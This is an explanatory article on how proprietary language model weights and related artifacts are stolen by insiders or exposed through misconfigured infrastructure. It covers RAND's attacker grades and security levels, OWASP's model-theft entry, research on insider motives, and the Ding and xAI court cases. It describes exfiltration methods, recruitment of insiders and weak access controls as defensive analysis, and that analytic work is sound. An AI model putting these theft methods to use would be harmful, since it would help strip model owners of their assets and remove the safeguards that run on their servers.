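# Theft of proprietary language models by insiders and through misconfigured infrastructure

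## What a proprietary language model consists of and what it means to steal one

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers. Training, a long and costly computation, sets these numbers. Some developers publish them for anyone to download. A proprietary model is one whose developer keeps them private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. Customers can reach it only through an application programming interface (API), which takes in requests and sends back answers.

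A proprietary language model can be stolen without anyone using its API. An insider, meaning someone who uses their authorised access against the organisation's interests or rules, can copy the model's files. A misconfiguration, meaning a setting that grants more access than the owner intended, can let an outsider reach the files even when all the software works as designed. Both are old problems in computer security, but most of what a language model's owner paid for is in one set of files, which anyone with suitable hardware can run.

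### What training leaves on disk

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that are random at the start of training. The training program feeds in text and compares the model's prediction of each next token (a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word) with the token that follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, it stops and writes the weights to storage.

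Developing a language model produces other files and records besides the weights. The training program periodically saves checkpoints, which are snapshots from which it can resume if hardware fails. A late checkpoint may perform nearly as well as the finished model. Developers also write code to train the model and code to run it. A configuration file records the architecture, meaning the number of layers in the network, their width and how they connect. Another file holds the rules for splitting text into tokens, and engineers keep notes on why they chose one design over another. A "model artifact" is any file or record of this kind that helps to run or rebuild a model. A model repository is the storage system or registry where an organisation keeps its artifacts and their versions.

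Weights differ from everything else on that list in their bulk, and the arithmetic is simple:

storage size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. A mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes up 140 gigabytes, and a very large one with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. Engineers can round the weights to fewer bits, which shrinks the file in proportion, though this lowers quality somewhat. A full training checkpoint is much bigger than the finished weights because it typically also stores a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages of its recent adjustments.

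| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | about 14 | 980 GB | 14 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1 | 70 GB | 1 TB |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 | 35 GB | 500 GB |

So the mid-sized model fits on a memory stick and the very large one on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, put the leading models of the time in the terabytes and said their size helps the defender, since a large transfer is easier to notice or block. The architecture has no such protection because it is so little information that, as RAND observed, it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer".

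### Where the copies accumulate

A company that trains a model ends up with several copies of it. RAND considered five environments in which an organisation has to protect weights. The first is training. The second is research, where researchers load the finished weights to adjust them further or experiment on them. The third is an internal deployment for the company's own staff. The fourth is the public API, which needs copies on inference servers, the machines that run the model for customers. A popular service needs many of these copies because each one can serve only a limited number of people at once. The fifth belongs to a partner or customer that runs the model on its own premises.

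Weights also exist in copies nobody planned, such as backups, old checkpoints, or a file that someone moved to a laptop for an afternoon's test. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protective measures, advises organisations to store weights on secure servers rather than local devices, presumably because people find local copies so convenient. The weights are only as secure as their least protected copy, so a company that guards its main repository very well can still, as the 2024 report pointed out, lose them through another copy with weaker security.

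### What a thief needs, and what running a copy costs

RAND named only two things that a thief needs besides the weights: knowledge of the architecture and the computing power to run the model.

Architecture is the smaller obstacle. A weight file is a collection of tables of numbers, usually with names, and the dimensions of the tables show how many layers the network has and how wide they are. So RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Some settings don't affect the dimensions, and a thief without the configuration file would have to find them by trial and error. Free software already runs many common designs, but an unusual one would take more work, which is one reason to steal the code as well.

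A thief with enough money can buy or rent the computing power to run a stolen model. One graphics processor (GPU) widely used in data centres has 80 gigabytes of memory. The 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs two of them just to hold the weights, or one after rounding to 4 bits. The trillion-parameter model needs 25, which in practice means four servers with eight GPUs each. That would be difficult for a hobbyist, but not for a company or anyone else able to rent the machines from a cloud provider.

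Training a model takes far more computation than generating an answer with it, because training processes so much more text. By a standard approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and generating text takes two. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and generating T tokens takes about 2NT. The ratio is 3D/T, regardless of the model's size. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 45 billion times as much computation as generating a 1,000-token answer. The owner has also paid for the data, the failed runs and the researchers' salaries.

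Training a model also costs far more in dollars than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, $78 million would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024 and were rough even then, but the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close.

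A thief who copies a model's weights does not get the usage limits, monitoring and any separate filters that run on the owner's servers, which is an advantage to someone who wants to misuse the model. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of a guide to AI security, describes how an attacker can try out hostile inputs on a copied model without those protections. The thief does lose out on the owner's next model, because the stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft and building a successor takes know-how that no weight file contains in usable form. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, treat this know-how as a separate thing to protect. They say that it sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can pass to a rival in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

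### Theft, leak, exposure and extraction

Model theft means copying a proprietary model's artifacts without authorisation. The original files stay in place and still work, so an owner who keeps poor records may never discover the theft.

The thief may want the copy for private use, such as running a competing service or studying the model for weaknesses, or may publish it. A leak is a disclosure that gives artifacts to the public or to people not entitled to them. Theft and leaks overlap, but either can occur without the other. An engineer who copies the weights and keeps them at home has stolen them but not leaked them. If she passes them to a rival firm, she has also leaked them. A colleague who uploads the wrong folder to a public website has caused a leak without intending to steal anything.

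A model's artifacts are exposed when outsiders could reach them, whether or not anyone does. A repository left open for a month was exposed for that month even if nobody visited it. If the owner kept no record of visits, nobody can say whether a theft took place, so it would be a mistake to report the exposure as either a theft or harmless.

Whether a thief keeps a stolen model private or publishes it matters most for what the owner can do afterwards. A court can order a known thief to delete a private copy, though proving that he has done so is hard. Nobody can recall a published model, because even if the owner persuades a website to take the file down, every copy already downloaded is complete, runs without contacting the owner, and can be copied again. With an API, by contrast, the owner can close an account or withdraw the model overnight. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably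 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral.

Model extraction is a different attack, carried out without access to the model's files. The attacker sends the model a great many queries and uses the answers to imitate it or reconstruct part of it, most often by training another model on them. OWASP's *LLM10* states that extraction cannot replicate a language model completely, and that some of the answers an attacker collects will be nonsense. Someone who copies the weights has the complete model, including any abilities the owner never offered to the public.

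### OWASP's entry and what became of it

Many security teams have worked from the definition in that *LLM10* entry, "Model Theft". It was published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of risks developers use as checklists. The entry was last of ten on OWASP's 2023–24 list for applications built on language models. It defines the risk as "unauthorized access and exfiltration of LLM models by malicious actors or APTs". Exfiltration is the removal of data from a network. APTs, or advanced persistent threats, are skilled and patient intruders, often backed by a state.

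The OWASP entry gives six examples of model theft, two of which concern a model's files. In one, a disgruntled employee leaks the model or related artifacts. Outsiders could then use what they learn to plan better attacks, or take the published material. In the other, an attacker gets into the company's model repository through a misconfiguration in its network or application security settings. The attacker could then start a competing service or extract sensitive information from the model.

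The other four examples concern extraction and related attacks on a running model from outside. The definition is loose, since it covers both a copied file and an imitation trained on API answers, and OWASP soon separated the two. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, records that the 2025 edition dropped model theft. The tenth place went to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which deals with applications that let users run far too many queries. The new entry still covers extraction, which depends on running many queries, but it leaves out the disgruntled employee and the misconfigured repository. Its recommended measures still include strict access controls on model repositories, although none of its examples describes anyone breaking into one.

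In August 2026 the foundation published a third edition. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth and still covers the theft of intellectual property through model cloning. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, lists the same ten categories in a new order, with one renamed. Improper output handling is now tenth. "LLM10" therefore means something different in each of the three editions, and RAND's lifecycle guide still uses it for model theft.

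The change in ranking does not show that theft of files has become rare. According to Invicti, the 2026 ranking rests three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Such databases mostly record flaws in software, and an employee who copies a file they have permission to read exploits no flaw. The ranking more likely changed because most developers who use the list rent a model through an API and have no weights to lose. The foundation's separate guide to AI security still covers such theft. It classifies the direct leak of a running model as a conventional security threat, and OWASP's *Development-time threats* counts model parameters and technical documentation among the sensitive assets of a development environment. This classification seems right, because the methods for stealing a weight file are largely the same as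 those for stealing any other file.

### How a system decides who may read a file

Most of those methods involve getting past two checks or exploiting their absence. The checks are authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do. A credential is anything the system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or a token, which is a long string of characters that a service issues so that a program can log in without anyone typing a password.

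When an engineer requests a weight file from a repository, the repository first authenticates her by matching a token from her computer to her account. It then checks what that account is authorised to do, and read-only access to the folder is enough for it to send the file. Neither step checks why she wants the file, so an engineer who intends to sell the model can obtain a copy even when both work correctly.

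Misconfigurations can bypass authentication or make authorisation too broad. If an administrator sets a storage folder to "public", the system skips authentication and serves anyone who finds the address. If a permission names all of a cloud provider's customers when the administrator meant one team, authentication still works, but every customer is authorised. A token works for whoever holds it, so if an engineer publishes code containing her token, anyone who finds it can use her access, and the repository cannot distinguish them from her. Programs also need credentials. An inference server has to fetch the weights when it starts, usually with nobody present to log in, so credentials that can read the weights tend to be stored on many machines.

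### RAND's attackers and security levels

How strong the checks need to be depends on who is trying to get past them. RAND's 2024 report aimed to give companies and governments a common scale for judging this, and drew on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security. Twelve came from national security agencies or the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

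From the literature and the interviews the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting to the weights or part of the way there. A vector went on the list if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
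- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, extraction among them
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate

The researchers also defined five grades of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), each with all the abilities of the grades below it. For every vector and every grade they recorded a score from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Each protective measure then went, as a starting point, into the lowest security level at which the matching attacker could plausibly use the vector it guards against. Further rounds of consultation adjusted the result.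 The levels take their definitions from the attackers:

| Security level | What a system at this level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1), including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2), of moderate effort or aimed at no one in particular |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), including disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
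| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) |
| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the world's most capable states (OC5) |

The scores are rounded expert opinions, not measurements, and RAND describes them as a conceptual centre of mass. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions varied more as the attackers grew stronger. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

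The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they generally regarded as a significant source of risk. RAND noted that many of the nine categories involve insider threats, well beyond bribery and extortion. Yet the scale covers insiders only from SL3, so a company can fully meet the SL2 standard with no defence designed against its own staff. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

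Misconfiguration has no attacker grade of its own. It is listed among the vectors as incorrect configuration or security policy implementation, in the category of bypassing the main security system. It fits the scale poorly, because the scale is based on the assumption that a stronger defence takes a stronger attacker to defeat. If someone leaves a repository open to the internet by mistake, an amateur can get what the company's other defences might have kept from a crime syndicate.

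## Who counts as an insider and how an insider theft proceeds

An insider already has access granted by the organisation, so they don't need anyone to leave a repository open. They differ from an honest colleague only in what they do with that access.

### Access rather than employment

An insider is someone who uses the access an organisation has given them to act against its interests or break its rules. Insiders can be employees, contractors or partners.

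Many security bodies use wider definitions. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers people who do harm with their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", and lists unintentional loss alongside espionage and sabotage. INSA (2015), from an association of American intelligence and security organisations, also includes unwitting harm and adds anyone who "once had" access. An expert in Security Magazine goes further and includes outsiders who have hijacked a legitimate account, as well as machine accounts and AI agents.

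Researchers who study crimes have tended to use a narrower definition. CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, by CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), counted only current or former employees, contractors and business partners who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access to steal confidential information. The wide definitions suit a security team that has to prevent every kind of loss. The narrow one is better for understanding theft, because deciding to copy a file and losing a password have little in common besides the damage they cause.

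Former employees are hard to classify. One who logs in through an account that nobody closed is still using access the organisation gave him, but a break-in uses no such access. Moore and colleagues nevertheless count as an insider a man who broke into his former employer's office to check the progress of a product he had worked on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the phrase "without authorisation" to the acquisition or transfer of information, not to the person's credentials. By this reasoning, an engineer who has permission to read the weights and load them on a research server still commits theft when she copies them to her own drive.

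### Six people who might be insiders

| Person | Insider? | Model theft? |
|---|---|---|
| An angry employee who publishes the weights | Yes | Yes, and also a leak |
| An employee who takes model files to a rival | Yes | Yes, and a leak once the rival has them |
| A recruited or planted spy who copies the weights | Yes | Yes, and a leak once the sponsor has them |
| A careless employee who loses a credential | No | No, though whoever finds it may commit one |
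| A customer's employee who shares a licensed copy | Yes | Yes, if the licence forbids the copy |
| A whistleblower who discloses a safety document | Yes, if she breaks a confidentiality rule | Usually not |

A planted spy counts as an insider. He got the job by deceit, but his access is real, and the repository's access controls don't distinguish him from other staff. It still matters to the owner that he is a spy, because he may have professional help and no career at the company to lose.

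The careless employee would be an insider under CISA's definition but not under CERT's, because she has not used her access to do anything. An outsider who finds her token and downloads the weights is the thief, but he isn't an insider either, because nobody granted him access. RAND acknowledges that a large part of insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, but it covers their mistakes under exposed credentials, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and incorrect configuration. That seems right, because vetting her for grudges or foreign contacts would not have prevented the theft, but a token that expired after an hour might have.

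A customer's employee can have access to a model because her employer is licensed to run it on its own machines. The model's owner did not hire her and may be unable to see the customer's logs, so its main protection is its contract with the customer. Whether copying the model is theft also depends on that contract. It may allow her to send a copy to a colleague in another office, but it almost certainly doesn't allow her to send one to a friend.

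Whistleblowers are the hardest case to classify. An employee who breaks a company rule by giving a regulator or a journalist an internal document reporting that a model failed a safety test meets the definition of an insider. But she has not stolen a model, because the document would not help anyone run or rebuild it and so isn't a model artifact. If the document included the architecture and the training method, it would count as model theft. Whether the law protects her is a separate question.

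A company that treats a whistleblower as a model thief punishes someone who has not stolen a model, and may teach her colleagues to keep quiet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their measures against insider threats, at the second of their five levels. This makes sense because an employee with a safe way to report a danger has less reason to publish files to prove it.

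### From access to use

An insider theft has five stages: access, motive, collection, removal, and use or publication. The order can vary. For example, a planted spy has a motive before gaining access.

Insiders usually receive their access for ordinary work. Of the 48 thieves that Moore and colleagues studied, 27 acted mainly alone, and three-quarters of these took information from their own area of responsibility. System administrators can often access everything, but they were not the biggest threat in CERT's data, according to a chapter from its guide to insider crime on InformIT. Granting access leaves a record of who received permission, when, and who approved it. This record is most useful to an investigator when someone asked for more access than their job required.

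An insider's motive may leave no trace on any computer. A refused promotion or a resignation will appear in personnel files, and colleagues may remember an argument, but if a rival quietly approaches an employee, there may be no evidence for the employer to find.

During collection, the insider gathers the files, perhaps the weights from one server and the configuration and code from another. An access log can record which account read each file and when, but an engineer who moves checkpoints between servers every day produces much the same entries. The log is more useful for detecting theft if the files belong to someone else's project or the volume is far above that engineer's normal use.

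In the removal stage, the insider moves the files out of the organisation's control, over the network or on a storage device. Network records can show the size and destination of a transfer, and a laptop can record that someone connected a drive. Large weight files are easiest to detect at this stage, but an engineer who has memorised a design can take it without leaving a technical trace.

Theft is easiest to detect when the thief publishes the model, since the owner can download the file and compare it with its own. Private use may stay hidden for years. The chapter on InformIT describes a large IT organisation that discovered a theft only when it saw a former employee at a trade show, selling a product remarkably like its own. A rival running a stolen language model behind an API would be harder to spot, because outsiders would see the model's answers but not its files. Some thieves never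 publish or use what they take. Of the 27 who acted mainly alone, 37 per cent took the information just in case they ever needed it.

### How outsiders use people on the inside

The insiders described so far mostly acted on their own initiative. RAND also considered attackers who get to the weights through someone else's access. It calls this human intelligence, the espionage term for obtaining information from people, and lists five attack vectors of this kind.

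The first is bribery and cooperation, in which the attacker pays an employee, persuades them to do a favour, or works with someone who already has a grudge or a cause. The employee may not recognise the bribe. For example, someone might pay them to "try out" a demonstration product that secretly gives the attacker access to the company's network. RAND's examples come from government espionage. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because she opposed American policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied purely for money, though people who knew him suggested other motives.

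In extortion, the attacker threatens the employee or their family instead of offering a reward. An attacker who has no leverage can create it by persuading the employee to break a small rule, such as copying one file that looks harmless. The attacker then reveals that the act was serious and threatens to report it unless the employee continues.

In candidate placement, the attacker trains someone to get hired. This takes years, but the training is still useful if one company rejects the candidate, because many organisations select staff by similar criteria. An intelligence agency may therefore already have suitable people when it first takes an interest in an AI company. RAND gives Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, as one example.

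The other two vectors work through the organisation. Under organisational leverage, an attacker makes an investment or a grant that looks innocent and later uses it to demand access. An investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution's software legitimate access to the company's systems. Under organisationally approved access, some or all of the company's leaders know about the arrangement and agree to it, often in secret and sometimes for payment. This last vector does not always fit the definition of theft, because a transfer of the weights is authorised if the people entitled to decide have agreed to it, even if it is bad for the public or the shareholders. An executive who hands over the weights without the other leaders' knowledge, however, is an insider.

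RAND points out that the recruiter can lie about who he is, which makes recruitment easier and less risky than most people assume. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help a supposed journalist or campaigner. In RAND's example, an attacker recruits an employee who thinks AI progress should slow down by inventing a scheme that claims to slow it. The categories of insider therefore overlap, since an angry employee who publishes weights on principle may unknowingly be carrying out a spy's plan.

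In their later study of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added seduction, former employees and elicitation (drawing out secrets in apparently innocent conversation). Their twenty workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, and thought that even an amateur could exploit former employees. These findings apply only partly to model weights, because nobody can give weights away in conversation.

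### Why a disgruntled employee ranks with a crime syndicate

RAND's third grade of attacker, OC3, covers both outside operations and insiders. The outside operation is comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months, with up to $1 million to spend and major cyberattack infrastructure, but no existing access to the target. The insider has far less money and expertise but significant access. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team.

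RAND groups insiders with some outside attackers because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. An insider such as a researcher has less skill and money, but her access makes up for this. The defences against the two groups overlap only partly, so the matching security level, SL3, includes everything needed against both. Many of the measures work against both groups. For example, an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop appears on the network as that employee, so a system that limits what the employee can copy also limits the outsider.

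The grouping can mislead in two ways. First, RAND's feasibility scores for OC3 describe whichever member of the group is best at each attack, so a high score for finding unknown software flaws is weak evidence that an angry researcher could find them. Second, the grade suits an insider who acts alone better than one who works for a state. The grades describe whole operations, so a spy backed by an intelligence agency would presumably belong in OC4 or OC5, and a company at SL3 should not assume it can stop him. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that planted employees remain difficult to detect even at the fourth of their levels, where the main defence is to limit how much any one person can access.

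RAND's experts agreed that insiders, whom SL2 leaves out, are a significant risk, but they gave widely varying answers about how feasible the human-intelligence vectors are. Only two of them specialised in insider threats. Their consensus is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't show how often insiders steal or why.

### How often insider thieves are disgruntled

OWASP's original entry on model theft gave a disgruntled employee as its example of an insider, and RAND's definition of OC3 also uses the word "disgruntled". Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* defines a disgruntled employee as one who is dissatisfied or feels discontent toward the employer. Some research supports the stereotype of the disgruntled insider, but most of that research is about sabotage, not theft.

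CERT's early work covered many insiders who had damaged their employers' systems. A Carnegie Mellon University presentation (2006) counted 54 cases of sabotage and 44 of fraud. According to Security Magazine, revenge was the most frequently reported motive in attacks on critical infrastructure, but not in banking and finance. Such results could mislead. In *Insider Threats*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005) noted that a CERT study of 49 insider attacks between 1996 and 2002 had looked at attacks on information systems, which are mostly destructive, so revenge was bound to be the main motive. He added that the study did not show how common insider attacks are.

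Moore and colleagues found expressed dissatisfaction in about nine (33 per cent) of the 27 cases where the thief acted mainly alone. The usual cause was a refused request for a raise, a promotion or a relocation, though the threat of layoffs also played a part. A third of the 27 used the information to get a new job or to benefit a new employer. These groups could overlap, and in the researchers' model they often do. A refusal makes the employee unhappy and less loyal, he looks for another job, and the offer gives him a reason to take information with him.

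The same model gives a larger role to entitlement, the feeling that one owns one's work. About 60 per cent of the 27 thieves had helped to develop what they stole or had signed an agreement about who owned it. Praise can strengthen the feeling. One of the researchers met an employee who was at significant risk of becoming a thief, and whose employer had told him that he had saved the company "millions of dollars". An AI researcher who has spent two years on a language model could easily feel the same way about it, even without a grievance.

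Very few insiders stole intellectual property to sell it, according to the CERT team's chapter on InformIT. The team had expected financial motives and recalls being "very wrong". Most insiders wanted the material for a new job, a business of their own, or a foreign government or organisation. Money surely matters to someone who hopes to impress a new employer, but the theft itself brings in no payment that an investigator could trace.

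A report described by Infosecurity Magazine found that about 65 per cent of insiders who stole intellectual property had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. About 20 per cent had been recruited by outsiders who wanted the data. More than half of the thieves acted within 30 days of leaving. Eric Shaw, a psychologist who co-wrote the report, nevertheless described them as "often disgruntled". Shaw also co-wrote CERT's 2011 study, so the report and the study should not count as independent evidence.

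Grievance appears even rarer in a much larger collection of cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse, roughly 1,100 of them judging by the paper's percentages. Only 51, or 4.6 per cent, showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of those were saboteurs. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14 per cent.

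| Source | Cases | Grievance | New job or business | Recruited by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 27 lone thieves, out of 48 | 33% expressed dissatisfaction | About a third used the material for a new job or employer | Not given |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Insider thieves of intellectual property | "Often" | About 65% already had one | About 20% |
| Software Engineering Institute | About 1,100 insiders, all offences | 4.6% | Not given | 14.0% |

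The gap between 33 and 4.6 per cent probably comes partly from the mix of offences and partly from the records. Someone who pads invoices need not dislike his employer, and a court file is unlikely to mention it if he does. Neither figure would include a resentful employee who told nobody.

The way the researchers chose their cases limits all these numbers. Moore and colleagues used only crimes committed and prosecuted in the United States with enough information to study, and they warn that nobody can generalise from them with confidence. The larger collection leaves out cases that ended in dismissal or a settlement. Both therefore miss thieves who were never caught and those whose employers settled quietly. CERT also treats national security espionage separately and excludes it from the 2019 figures, so we can infer little from the 14 per cent about recruitment by states. All the cases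 predate the first commercial language-model services, and they are better evidence about people who take valuable files to their next job than about people who would publish a model on principle.

A planned departure is probably a more useful warning sign than dissatisfaction, though neither is reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people can reach a company's weights. In one year, 60 of them show some dissatisfaction, 40 leave, and one leaver steals the weights. If the thief resembles Moore's 27, checking the 60 dissatisfied employees would include the thief about one time in three. If the figure in Infosecurity Magazine holds and the logs are good, reviewing what the 40 leavers copied in their last 30 days would find the theft slightly more than half the time, but it would also cover 39 people who had done nothing wrong.

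## What insiders at AI companies have taken

Linwei Ding did most of his copying from Google more than seven months before he left, so a review of only his last 30 days would have missed most of what he took. His is the only case here that a jury has decided. xAI says that one of its engineers admitted to a theft, and a former OpenAI engineer denies a charge of secretly recording conversations. Nobody has shown that any of the three took a model's weights. Meta's weights leaked in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024, apparently through outsiders to whom the companies had given copies.

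### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*, he was on the team that designs and maintains Google's AI supercomputers, in which thousands of chips work together to train and run models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the supercomputers' hardware and software. Like most of the lone thieves Moore and colleagues studied, he took material from his own area of work.

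According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the stolen files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The list includes no model weights, and it is debatable whether the files were model artifacts at all. They would help a rival build a data centre for training its own models, but nobody could use them to run or reconstruct Gemini, Google's main language model.

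Prosecutors said that Ding uploaded files from his work laptop to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the contents of Google's files into the laptop's note-taking application, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. A monitoring program that looked for the original files would probably not have recognised the PDFs.

Prosecutors first alleged that Ding took more than 500 files, then raised the number to more than 1,000 in a new indictment in 2025. At the trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits are more than 20,000 times as large, so a cap on data transfers that would stop someone from removing the weights might not have slowed Ding.

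The 2024 indictment also gives the prosecution's account of how Google found out. In early December 2023 the company noticed that Ding, who was then in China, had uploaded files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google searched its network records and found the earlier uploads only after learning, at the end of the month, that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The IT organisation in CERT's files that saw its own product at a trade show also discovered a theft through the thief's new business.

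Prosecutors said that around June 2022, shortly after the uploads began, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company called Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to prosecutors, Ding did not tell Google about either company, and while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his ID card to make it look as though he was in the office. His apparent motive was to build his own business, which is one of the motives CERT found most often among people who steal intellectual property.

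In March 2024 a grand jury charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. By his trial in January 2026, he faced fourteen counts. According to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government.

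In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that no rational jury could have concluded from the evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The seven theft convictions remained. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria said it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. He ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

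Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Unless his appeal succeeds, the courts have established that he stole Google's secrets, but not that he did it for China. In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without a jury's agreement, so they add nothing to the evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state.

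### Xuechen Li and the job at OpenAI

The case against Xuechen Li has not reached a verdict. Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* reports that xAI told the court he had access to components "across the entirety of xAI's technology stack", meaning all the layers of software and equipment behind its product. He therefore had much wider access than Ding.

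xAI sued him in August 2025. It alleges that he uploaded confidential data to a personal storage system on 25 July, three days before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. In its complaint the company also says that he renamed and compressed the files first and deleted records from his computer, and that it discovered the upload in August while reviewing logs from its security software. All of this is one side's account.

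xAI also says that Li confessed. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), the company told the court that he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he stole secrets and tried to cover his tracks. A written admission is much stronger evidence than an accusation, but this one comes from the complaint of the company suing him, which makes it weaker than a guilty plea or a verdict.

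A court granted xAI a temporary restraining order against Li. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, the court found in granting it that xAI was likely to succeed with its trade-secret claim. That finding was preliminary, because judges issue such orders quickly to prevent harm while a case continues.

xAI then brought a separate case against OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed it in February 2026 because, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports, xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had merely pointed to eight employees who left for it at about the same time. xAI tried again with a complaint that concentrated on Li. It said that he had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and had discussed information connected with Grok 4, a model that xAI released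 in July 2025.

Lin dismissed the new version in June. She considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past projects, and found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, she also barred xAI from filing the same claim again. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's trade secrets. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it leaves open whether Li took anything.

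It is unclear exactly what he is supposed to have taken. xAI described the material vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". Reports of the complaint do not mention Grok's weights. He might have been able to reach them, since he had access to the whole stack, but xAI would probably have stressed their loss because it would have been the clearest way to show the court how much was at stake.

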